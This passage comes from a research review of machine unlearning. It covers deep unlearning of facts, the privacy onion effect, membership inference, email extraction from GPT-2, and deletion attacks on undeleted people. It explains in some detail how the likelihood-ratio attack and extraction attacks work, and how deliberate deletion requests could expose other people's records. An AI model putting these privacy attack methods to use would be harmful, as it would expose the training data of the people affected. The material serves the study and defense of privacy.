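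Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other loss. Deep unlearning, which must also stop the target from being deduced from other facts, was much harder, and none of the four methods reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. When recall was at least 80%, the best accuracy was 77%, from gradient ascent on Llama2-7B. Even 80% recall is a lenient standard, because one surviving fact from the minimal set may be enough to restore the deduction. The damage was concentrated near the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts at that level of recall, but only about 60% of the family relationships.

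Real facts rarely follow from each other so neatly, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested 200 real-world facts in each of two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts up to three links from the target and collected those it still affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how well the target followed from these facts. A drop from 4 before unlearning to 1 afterward counted as 75% effective.

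For most combinations of model and method, effectiveness was at least 20% lower on this test than on a test of the target alone. Some of these drops are small in absolute terms. One was 52%, but effectiveness fell only from 0.157 to 0.076, because the method had barely removed the target in the first place. Methods that preserve more nearby knowledge tend to leave more from which the target can be inferred. After gradient ascent with a retain term, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answers to 85% of other nearby questions, but effectiveness fell from 0.70 to 0.53 when the test included related facts. With another method, SCRUB, effectiveness fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, but just 61% of nearby answers stayed the same.

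One of the targets was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's answers about this fact became uncertain. Its answers still linked the architects to a company called Brookfield Office Properties and still identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. Someone could reasonably guess the target from these two facts, but they don't prove it.

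Wang, Niu and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models, using 100 relationships with many supporting routes from the Harry Potter books. Their score for the supporting routes is 0 if the model's confidence in them is unchanged and 1 if every route is broken. The table gives results for NPO with a retain term.

| Model | Facts removed | Weakening of supporting routes | Other nearby answers unchanged |
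|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 20% |

The minimum cut is a much better compromise than removing everything, though many routes survive it in Gemma. The "targets only" rows are evidence against the view that removal is too narrow, because removing the targets alone already weakened many supporting routes. The score was 0.80 with plain gradient ascent on Qwen. This may be partly because all the targets concern the same characters, so one target can support another.

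The outcome was very different when Wang, Niu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Removing only the targets then gave scores between −0.64 and 0.11 in Qwen. A negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts. It had already answered all of these facts correctly, so it became more confident without learning anything new. Whether neighbors stay intact therefore depends a good deal on how the developer trains the model.

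### Does the model make the inference itself?

In these deep unlearning tests, Wu and colleagues used written rules to do the reasoning, and Wei and colleagues used o4-mini, rather than the unlearned model itself. The results show that a patient user could recover a fact, but the unlearned model might still fail to infer it on its own.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested unlearned models on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The questions took six logical forms, including chains of facts and elimination of alternatives, and the study measured the change in accuracy relative to the original model. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 72% on direct questions, 83% on chains and only 33% on elimination questions, so chains leaked less than direct questions and elimination questions leaked more. A method that shifts the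 model's attention away from important words cut accuracy on elimination questions by 71%, but accuracy on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case rose by 55%.

These results show that a direct question can fail to detect surviving knowledge. They are weaker evidence that models rebuild a removed fact from its neighbors, because the test questions usually depend on the removed fact rather than ask for it. For example, suppose a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a French citizen but can still name the continent of his country of citizenship. It may have inferred the continent from other facts, or it may retain the fact that he was French but no longer output it in response to a direct question.

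### Entanglement and leakage

If connections lead back to a removed fact, well-connected facts should leak more than isolated ones. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on four models of 2.7 to 13 billion weights, with questions about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a network that links names which occur together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. They then scored 1,200 questions per subject with a formula:

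entanglement score = sum, over the names in the question, of (number of mentions × 0.85ʰ)

Here h is the number of links from a name to the nearest central figure in the network. A central figure adds 1 per mention, and someone two links away adds 0.72. This kind of entanglement comes from the source texts and the wording of the question, whereas Baser and colleagues measured entanglement in the model's activations.

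| Condition | Correlation between score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After training on generic replacement answers | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting | −0.25 to −0.14 |

The ranges cover averages for the different models and subjects, and the sign was the same in all eight combinations. The effects after unlearning are modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in recall and one of −0.25 for about 6%.

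Better-connected facts leaked more after training on replacement answers, as the argument predicts, but less after gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the weights that connected facts share, which is also how the first view explains damage to neighbors.

To look for a causal effect, they reworded questions to raise or lower the score without changing their meaning. Raising the score of low-scoring questions increased correct recall from 11% to 69% after replacement training, but reduced recall from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering the score of high-scoring questions reduced recall from 74% to 12% after replacement training, but increased recall from 37% to 62% after gradient ascent.

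All four changes are large and go in the direction the correlations predict. However, rewording a question changes its clues but not the model's knowledge. The starting figures are also puzzling because, after gradient ascent but before rewording, models answered 37% of the high-scoring questions correctly and only 13% of the low-scoring ones, the reverse of what a negative correlation would suggest. The experiment is good evidence that wording affects what leaks, but weaker evidence about how the model stores the facts.

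### Recombining harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues claim that the argument also applies to dangerous skills, where it matters most for safety. A model that has unlearned particular routes for making a chemical might find another route from its general knowledge of chemistry, and one that has unlearned security exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts. They suggest that the new chemical routes could be harder to detect. They conclude that testers should check whether the model can rebuild the removed capability from its remaining knowledge, as well as whether it can repeat the removed text.

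Barez and colleagues argue for this view without an experiment of their own, and the standard benchmark, WMDP, does not test it. Qian and colleagues note that WMDP has no questions designed to reach removed knowledge through several steps. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would remove a known result, along with the facts that would reveal it, and then see whether the model can derive it again. The first tests would be in mathematics and algorithms, with chemistry and biology left for later.

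Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran an experiment of this general kind on harmless skills. They made three small models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, then gave them programming problems whose solutions run fast enough only with the missing algorithm. The models could run code and received criticism of their failed attempts, usually from another copy of the same model. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

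| Model | Success with no hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and none ever recovered the other nine. Gemma recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88% of attempts, but never recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Recovery seems to depend heavily on difficulty. The models together recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings and none of the six with high ratings.

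Some successes may come from memory that survived unlearning, so Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as an approximate upper limit on how often the models reinvented an algorithm. The limit applies only to models of 4 to 12 billion weights. The strongest current models reason far better and would probably recover more.

### Knowing facts and having a skill

One objection is that inferring a fact is much easier than acquiring a practical skill. Someone who knows who Ana's and Ben's parents are can infer in one step that they are siblings, but someone who knows the chemistry of yeast and has read a recipe may still bake a bad loaf. Barez and colleagues themselves distinguish knowledge, which is often local, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge combine.

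The objection is a good reason not to treat family-tree results as evidence about weapons. If a task takes ten steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole task about 35% of the time. But a capability spread over many pieces of ordinary knowledge is also harder to remove, because there is no single fact that a developer can delete.

Feedback can also make up for unreliable steps. A programmer can run code, see it fail and try again within seconds, as the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could. Laboratory work is slower, costs more and depends on manual skill. Recombination is therefore probably a more immediate concern for hacking than for biology, though nobody has yet made this comparison with an unlearned model. Step-by-step instructions also more than doubled the success rate of all three models, so a user who can supply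 the missing steps needs less from the model.

A neighbor can matter more after the removal without improving. In the family tree, the model knows Ana's and Ben's parents exactly as well as it did before, so the knowledge-delta for those facts is zero. Before the removal, nobody needed those facts to learn that Ana and Ben are siblings, because the model would say so directly. Now that the target is gone, they are the only way to find out.

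## The view that removal exposes neighbors: the privacy onion effect

In the family tree, the removal did not make the neighbors easier to extract from the model. In other cases, a removal can make what remains easier to detect or extract. Most of the evidence for this comes from privacy research, where the target is a set of training records, such as photographs or email addresses, and the neighbors are records that stay in the training data. That evidence does not establish whether skills behave like records.

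### How membership inference works

Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans of its cancer patients. Anyone who can tell that a particular person's scan was in the training data learns that the person had cancer, even if the model never reproduces the scan. This attack, called membership inference, works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on.

How much more confident depends on the example. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, define the memorization of a record as its influence on the model's own prediction for it:

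memorization = performance on the record after training with it − performance on the record after training without it

In an invented example, a model recognizes an ordinary photograph of a cat 99% of the time if it trained on that photograph and 98% if it didn't. For a cat in a pumpkin costume, the figures might be 95% and 40%. The memorization score is the difference between the two rates, which is one point for the ordinary cat and 55 for the costumed one. Outliers like the costumed cat are therefore the easiest to identify as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) also found that images far from the center of their class were particularly vulnerable.

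The standard attack for measuring this risk is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA.

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models", each on a random half of the data, so that about half of them have trained on any given image.
2. For each image, the attacker records how confidently the shadow models classify it, and keeps the models that trained on it apart from those that didn't.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
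4. The attacker then looks up the real model's confidence on the image and checks which curve makes that value more likely.

Suppose the two curves for the costumed cat have averages of 6 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the real model's confidence is 5. That confidence is about 55 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, so the image was almost certainly in the training data. If the averages for the ordinary cat are 6 and 5.5, the same confidence is about 0.7 times as likely under the first curve, which is hardly evidence either way.

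Researchers summarize an attack's results on a single image as its *advantage*, which is twice its success rate minus one. An advantage of 0 means the attack does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it is always right. Averaging over a whole dataset can mislead, because an attacker who names only a few people but is nearly always right does more harm than one who guesses about everyone and is right 55% of the time. Researchers therefore set a very low false-positive rate (the rate of false alarms) and measure the share of training records the attacker still identifies.

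### The onion experiment

If a few outliers account for most of the risk, deleting them and retraining is an obvious defense. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard datasets that each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and used LiRA to score how exposed each image was. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on random halves of the remaining 45,000, and scored those 45,000 again.

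The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Images under attack | Data available for training | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed | All 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 less exposed | Only those 45,000 | 0.6% |

The second row shows the fifteenfold improvement expected from the defense if nothing else had changed. The actual improvement was about two and a half times. Each model trains on about 22,500 of the 45,000 images, so the attack identified about 23 of them before the removal and 135 afterward. On CIFAR-100, the expected improvement was fivefold, and the actual improvement again fell well short.

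Carlini and colleagues named this the *privacy onion effect*, because removing one layer of vulnerable records exposes another. They got almost the same final result when they removed the images gradually, taking out 100 in each of 50 rounds and recalculating the scores after each round. Over 80% of the images from the original removal were also removed this way.

The sixfold gap between 0.1% and 0.6% may be slightly too large. For the 0.1% figure, the researchers set the false-alarm threshold using all 50,000 images, and the actual false-alarm rate for images outside the most exposed group could have been below 0.01%. A looser threshold would then have identified more of those images. But this can't explain the whole effect, because the attack's advantage on some individual images also rose steeply, and that measure doesn't depend on the threshold.

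Removal exposed these neighbors without strengthening them. The retrained models were up to two percentage points less accurate than the originals, so there is no sign that they had become better at recognizing images. They had never seen the deleted images, so the exposure did not come from a flaw in the removal method. An unlearning method that perfectly imitated retraining would therefore also produce the onion effect.

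### Support vectors

A support vector machine, a much simpler kind of model, gives some intuition for why this happens. It separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. Suppose one class has examples at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the other has examples at 7, 8 and 9. The boundary lies halfway between 3 and 7, at 5. The example at 2 has no effect on the boundary, so nobody could tell from the boundary whether that example was in the training data.

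If the owner of the example at 3 has it deleted, the boundary moves to 4.5, halfway between 2 and 7. Anyone who knows about the example at 7 can now work out that the nearest example on the other side is at 2. The example at 2 hasn't changed, but it now helps determine the boundary.

Neural networks have no such explicit rule, so Carlini and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. They had to rule out several less interesting explanations for what they saw in their image classifiers.

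### Four explanations that failed

The researchers checked whether the scores were noisy by calculating them separately from two sets of 100,000 models. If many images were about equally exposed, random error would decide which 5,000 they removed, and some of the rest would look more exposed in a second measurement by luck. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in both.

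Another possibility is that models memorize more when they have less data. Carlini and colleagues tested this by removing 5,000 random images in one run and the 5,000 least exposed images in another. Neither removal noticeably changed the attack's success rate, so the effect depends on which images are removed rather than how many.

A third explanation is that a model has limited capacity for memorizing unusual images, so deleting some frees capacity for others. If so, filling that capacity again should protect the remaining images. The researchers replaced the 5,000 deleted images with 5,000 randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100, whose labels a model can learn only by memorizing them. The replacements made no significant difference to how exposed the other 45,000 images were.

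CIFAR-10 also contains many near-identical pictures. If two copies of a picture are in the training data, the model will be confident about both even if one is deleted, so each copy makes the other harder for the attack to detect. But the onion effect persisted when the researchers removed 5,275 duplicates and repeated the experiment.

### Local masking

Carlini and colleagues favor the explanation that outliers hide other images as duplicates do, but less completely. In the invented example, suppose the training data also contains a photograph of a dog-sized cat in a ghost costume. A model trained on this picture might recognize the pumpkin cat 70% of the time without having seen it. The pumpkin cat's memorization score is then 95 − 70 = 25 points. If someone deletes the ghost cat, the score rises to 55, although the pumpkin cat's image hasn't changed.

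To look for such masking, the researchers estimated how much the absence of each training image raised the attack's accuracy on a chosen image. A neighbor here is therefore an image that strongly influences another's exposure, whether or not the two look alike. For each of the chosen images, ten from each of three groups, they removed the 25 most influential other images and measured the attack's advantage again.

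| Chosen images | Advantage before | Advantage after removing 25 others | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the original removal had exposed most | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Random images | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Images that were almost perfectly safe | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Removing all 5,000 outliers had raised the advantage for the first group from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing just 25 well-chosen images produced more than half of that rise. This also explains why the random-label images from CIFAR-100 gave no protection. They were too unlike the CIFAR-10 images to mask them.

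This is good evidence that masking is local, but ten images per group is a small sample. Carlini and colleagues also argue that the effect is mostly confined to a second layer of outliers. The safe images fit this claim less well, because their advantage rose by more than that of the random images and reached 0.22 for some of them. A record that looks safe in a test may therefore be safe only because of a handful of other people's records.

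An attacker could exploit this by requesting deletion of the records that mask a particular person. Carlini and colleagues describe this possibility but didn't test it with real deletion requests, and an attacker would first need to know a lot about the training data.

### Repetitions and a counterexample

Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, removed three successive layers of outliers from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from versions of both with a built-in bias. The remaining images were still exposed to membership inference after each removal, and the models became less accurate.

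They found this both with and without *differential privacy*, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Training methods usually provide it by adding random noise to each update. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. For any possible outcome of training,

probability with the record ≤ eᵋ × probability without the record + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Hassanpour and colleagues used an ε of 8, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of almost 3,000, so the formal protection was loose.

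*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a case without an onion effect. The researchers tested a defense that filters out the most vulnerable records, using 1,000 models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with differential privacy at an ε of 10. The most vulnerable record was a blank image they had planted. After filtering, no other image became nearly as exposed as the blank one had been. Once corrected for the number of images tested, the measured leak from the most exposed remaining image fell to zero.

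The study concludes that the effect depends on the algorithm, but local masking suggests another explanation. A blank image resembles no handwritten digit, so it probably wasn't hiding any of them. The comparison could also miss the effect, because an ordinary image could become more exposed and still be much safer than a planted outlier.

Carlini and colleagues explain that copying a vulnerable record instead of deleting it doesn't protect it, because the copies enter or leave the training data together, and a model trained on two copies is easier to tell apart from one trained on none. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) proposes obscuring the most vulnerable records during training while keeping them in the dataset, partly in the hope that this won't expose the next layer of records.

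### Email addresses in language models

Membership inference rarely works well on large language models, so in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) looked for a more direct leak, in which a model writes out personal data from its training text. They took email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a company's emails, and inserted each one exactly once into Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on those articles.

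To extract addresses, they gave the model 25,000 short, random snippets of web text and let it continue each one using *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. They then removed every address that came out, trained a new model from the same starting point and gave it the same 25,000 snippets. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. They removed those too, and after the fourth round of removal and retraining, no further addresses appeared.

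Two models can differ even if they train on the same data, because graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order. As a control, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without removing anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than these controls. If removal had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but still a possible one.

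The newly extracted addresses had been close to extraction from the beginning. The original model already gave them a lower *perplexity* than addresses that never came out, meaning it assigned their text a higher probability. The addresses it had output in the first round also had low perplexity.

This shows which addresses are likely to surface next, but not why a removal brings them out. One possible reason is greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely continuation. Suppose that after some prompt the model gives one address a probability of 40% and another 35%. It will never write the second. If the first is missing from the training data, the second may become the most likely continuation without gaining any probability. Borkar and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their description of addresses hidden behind a first layer.

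New extractions stopped after four rounds, but this is weak evidence that the remaining addresses were safe. In another comparison, Borkar and colleagues sampled each token at random from the model's 40 most likely, which extracted up to 800 times as many addresses as greedy decoding. They note that different prompts or sampling methods might have revealed more.

### Random removals and additions

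In the image study, removing random records made no difference. But when Borkar and colleagues removed a random 10% of the addresses, new ones still appeared. The two findings may be compatible, because Carlini and colleagues measured the attack's overall success rate on the remaining images, while Borkar and colleagues counted newly exposed addresses. If a random removal exposes 20 records and hides another 20, the overall rate stays the same even though 20 records are newly exposed.

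Adding addresses to the training data also increased extraction. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, with everything else unchanged. Sampling among the 40 most likely tokens, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Addresses in both models' training data also became easier to extract. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller dataset and a larger one, they extracted more of the shared addresses from the model trained on the larger one. For the first 10% of addresses, extraction rose by a factor of about 7.5.

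Read in reverse, this experiment tests random removal, and it gives the opposite result. In 41 of 45 cases, going from a larger dataset to a smaller one made the remaining addresses harder to extract. The results probably differ because of the decoding method. The removal experiments used greedy decoding, which shows only the most likely output for each prompt, so a removal can reveal an output that previously ranked second. Random sampling can also produce less likely outputs, and with this method the main effect seems to be that a model trained on fewer addresses outputs fewer of them. Removal can therefore expose particular people while making the remaining group safer on average.

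### Assisted memorization

The same study found that training on one person's address can reveal another's. Sometimes a model can't be made to write an address soon after training on it, but writes it later, after training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this *assisted memorization*. It accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments, and they also saw it in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B.

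Shared fragments of text seem to be the main cause. The researchers collected 177 addresses that had become extractable in this way, restored the model to its state before the decisive stretch of training, and repeated that stretch without any text containing the names in those addresses. Only 10 of the 177 (6%) then became extractable. In a smaller test with four addresses, they replaced the decisive stretch with new, randomly chosen text, and the addresses could be extracted in about 36% of trials. The much lower rate after filtering suggests that the shared names matter and that retraining alone doesn't explain the drop.

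*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B. It compared passages the model had memorized word for word with unmemorized passages that started at a similar loss and were equally quick to learn. The memorized passages usually shared many more fragments with the rest of the training data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median number of shared fragments was about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the others.

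Similar records therefore appear to protect each other in the image study but endanger each other in the email study, probably because the two attacks measure different things. Membership inference measures how much a model depends on one particular record, and the model depends less on that record when it can learn the same thing from similar ones. Extraction tests whether the model can produce the record, which similar records make easier. A developer who deletes everything that resembles a sensitive record could make that record harder to extract but easier to identify as training data.

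### When other people delete their data

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people the right to have their data deleted. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) studied how such deletions can affect people whose data remains. Their simplest example uses a median. Suppose five people earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and a company publishes the median, $50,000. Alice, who earns $60,000, then has her record deleted. The company publishes a new median, using the lower of the two middle salaries that remain, which is $40,000. Alice's deletion has therefore revealed the salary of someone who didn't request a deletion.

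An exact median always reveals somebody's salary, so a skeptic could object that it shouldn't be published even if nobody deletes their data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that is safe as long as nobody deletes anything. A curator holds data on many people, plus some of the attacker's dummy records. The curator has a long, fixed list of questions of the form "How many people in this group are in the data?" and publishes slightly noisy answers to one batch of them. The number of dummy records determines which batch.

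One batch of noisy answers satisfies differential privacy and reveals very little about anyone. But each time the attacker deletes some dummies, the curator has to release a new batch. An older theorem shows that with n well-chosen questions about n possible people, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset if the typical error is well below √n. With 10,000 possible people, √n is 100, so noise that shifts each count by about 10 wouldn't protect them. The attacker needs only a very small share of the records. No algorithm can prevent this, because any curator who keeps the answers accurate after every deletion reveals the same information.

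The proof shows that matching a retrained model, the usual goal of unlearning, doesn't in general protect the people whose data remains. But the task is artificial, and the proof doesn't show that deletions from an ordinary neural network leak nearly everything. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues also simulated a more natural case, an algorithm that sorts points on a line into two clusters and publishes the center of each. Attackers who deleted their own points one at a time and watched the centers move could work out the exact positions of several other people's points.

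The researchers propose a different standard, which they call *undeleted-safe*. An algorithm meets it if an attacker who sees every update learns nothing about the remaining people beyond what follows from the first published result and the deleted records. More formally, a simulator given only that result and those records must be able to produce a sequence of updates practically indistinguishable from the real one.

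A noisy sum can meet this standard, though an exact median does not. If the curator first publishes a noisy total of 502 and someone with a value of 40 leaves, the curator subtracts 40 and publishes 462. Anyone who knew the deleted value could have done this subtraction, so the update reveals nothing about the others. Recalculating the sum with fresh noise would be less safe, because an attacker could average the noise away over many deletions. Subtracting the deleted person's contribution also works for any algorithm that depends on the data only through a modest number of sums.

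The standard protects only the people whose records remain. It doesn't cover what the first result revealed, and it lets an attacker learn the value of each deleted record. A curator could even satisfy it by ignoring all deletion requests, since results that never change reveal nothing new. It can therefore supplement a requirement to delete data but not replace one. It is also unclear how a developer would apply the standard to large neural networks, which don't reduce to a short list of sums.

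### Separating removal from comparison

Deleting some people's data can harm the people whose data remain in two ways. The new model may be more revealing by itself, as in the onion effect. Or an attacker may learn more by comparing the models from before and after the deletion, even if neither is especially revealing alone.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Dual-View Inference Attack*. They trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, then removed 5% of the training images by retraining without them. The attack had to distinguish 500 images that had stayed in the training data from 500 that no model had seen. The table shows the attack's accuracy with the same inference method each time, where guessing would score 50%.

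| Dataset and classifier | Original model only | Retrained model only | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The removal itself raised the attack's accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of just over one point, so these increases could be noise. Using the difference in confidence between the two models added another 8 to 13 points. Xue and colleagues explain that a model stays confident about images it has memorized, while its confidence in unfamiliar images shifts when the training data changes. If the two models have similar confidence in an image, it was therefore probably in the training data of both.

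Some of this gain may have little to do with deletion. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points would probably also disagree more about unfamiliar images than about memorized ones. Comparing such a pair would show how much of the gain comes from having two models rather than from the removal. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers also lost 14 points of accuracy on new images after retraining. That is a surprisingly large fall for a 5% removal, and it would make unfamiliar images easier to spot. However, the comparison also worked on the SVHN models, which lost less than a point.

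Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a much larger effect from the removal itself. They tested five ways of removing data from a ResNet-18 image classifier, including retraining and gradient ascent, on three datasets. An existing attack correctly identified 63% to 83% of the retained images as training data before the removal, and 74% to 93% afterward. The increase ranged from 2.8 to 15 percentage points. Their own attack, which compares the models from before and after the removal, added another 0.1 to 12.5 points.

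These figures cover only the images that were in the training data. An attack that labeled every image as training data would score 100% on this measure, so part of the increase could come from the attack labeling more images that way after the removal. Xue and colleagues' scores also count images wrongly labeled as training data, which makes them better evidence on this point. Fu and colleagues also give two sets of figures for the same retraining experiments, which differ by two to three points. A large rise after random deletions would also be surprising, because Carlini and colleagues saw no change when they removed 10% of their images at random.

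For ordinary deletion requests, the comparison between models is therefore probably the larger risk, at least for image classifiers. The onion effect remains a concern when the people whose data is deleted are outliers, which may well be the case if people who learn they are at risk are the most likely to ask for deletion.

The two kinds of harm require different precautions. A company that offers its model only as an online service can withdraw the old version when it releases the new one, though an attacker may have saved earlier answers. Companies can't recall weights they have published, so anyone who kept a copy can compare it with every later version.

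Both groups also tested defenses applied during training. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, differential privacy reduced the attack to between 49% and 54%, close to guessing, but the classifiers' accuracy on new images fell by 33 to 43 points. Fu and colleagues had more success with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. On CIFAR-10, it lowered their attack's overall score from 63 to 44 out of 100. Guessing would score about 33, because the attack had to sort images into retained, deleted and never seen. The classifier's accuracy fell from 68% to 63%.

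### Testing for exposure

Carlini and colleagues conclude that a privacy test is valid only for the exact dataset and model tested, because a few deletions can put someone at risk who was safe before. This is awkward for regulators such as the European Data Protection Board, which published draft guidelines on anonymization in July 2026 that also cover AI models. The Board treats data as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it.

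Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that existing tests are poorly suited to that requirement. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it will flag about one in a set of 1,000 training records even when nothing leaks, so two or three people who really are exposed would hardly stand out. A removal may likewise expose only a few people among thousands, which makes the onion effect hard to detect.

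Repeating the test after each deletion may also be impossible. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model, finds no significant leak and releases it. Someone then withdraws consent and asks for erasure. To find out how much the model reveals about that person, the company would have to compare versions trained with and without their records, which it can't do once it has deleted the original training data.

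## Whether removal can make a remaining skill stronger

In the onion experiments, removal made some training records easier to detect, while the classifiers became slightly less accurate. With dangerous skills, the worry is that removing one might strengthen another. If removing virology made a model better at bacteriology or hacking, unlearning could create a new hazard while reducing an old one.

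### What the analogy needs

For skills to behave like the records in the image study, the target skill must mask a neighboring one before removal, as the ghost cat masked the pumpkin cat, and the model must have a way to readjust afterward. Carlini and colleagues trained new models from scratch after each deletion, so the remaining images could take on a larger role. Unlearning usually gives a finished model a short run of extra training, which doesn't reward better performance on the neighboring skill unless the retain set contains something similar.

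Finally, a remaining skill has become stronger only if the model performs it better. Membership inference measures how much a model depends on one record given all the others. A model can likewise come to depend more on one skill without getting better at it. Suppose a model can find 12 × 12 either by remembering the answer or by calculating it. If a researcher disables calculation, the model still remembers the answer, so calculation appears unimportant. If a developer has already removed the memorized multiplication table, the model can no longer answer once calculation is disabled. Removing the table makes the model depend much more on calculation but doesn't make its calculations more accurate.

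A more common reason to expect a gain is that removal might free capacity for other skills. The image study tested this idea directly, though only in small image classifiers, and did not support it. Filling the freed capacity with other hard-to-memorize images made no difference to the onion effect.

### A masked neighbor in code completion

Masking is easiest to picture with outdated computer code. Software libraries regularly replace old functions with new ones, and models trained on old code keep suggesting the old ones. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. They used only snippets that the original model had completed with the outdated function at least once in five tries. In one example, a model's five completions of the same snippet used the outdated function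 once, the recommended replacement once and other functions three times.

Removing the outdated function could make its replacement more common simply because probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model completes a line with the outdated function 40% of the time, the replacement 30% and something else 30%. If unlearning cuts the outdated function to zero and the other two keep their proportions, the replacement rises to 50%. The model could already produce both functions, so the removal has exposed the replacement without strengthening it.

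The freed probability can go to functions other than the replacement, or damage to shared weights can outweigh any gain. Liu and colleagues found that Gradient Difference disrupted useful completions less than gradient ascent and two other methods did, and that it better preserved the models' use of the replacements. But Gradient Difference also trains on retained code, so if a model did start to use a replacement more often, that training, rather than the removal, could be the cause.

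This kind of masking requires the two answers to compete for the same prompt. Specific questions about a virus and a bacterium have different right answers, so removing one doesn't make the model more likely to give the other. Answers are more likely to compete when the request is open-ended, because a model that has lost its first suggestion may offer its second.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

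Classifiers often rely on shortcuts, which are clues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to one shortcut when training suppresses another. They trained classifiers on their UrbanCars dataset to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of city cars have a city background and 95% have a city object next to them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars follow the same pattern with fields and cows.

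The researchers measured how far accuracy fell when the background, the object or both pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the results for one method, which balances the training data by discarding images.

| Training | Drop when only the background misleads | Drop when only the object misleads | Drop when both mislead |
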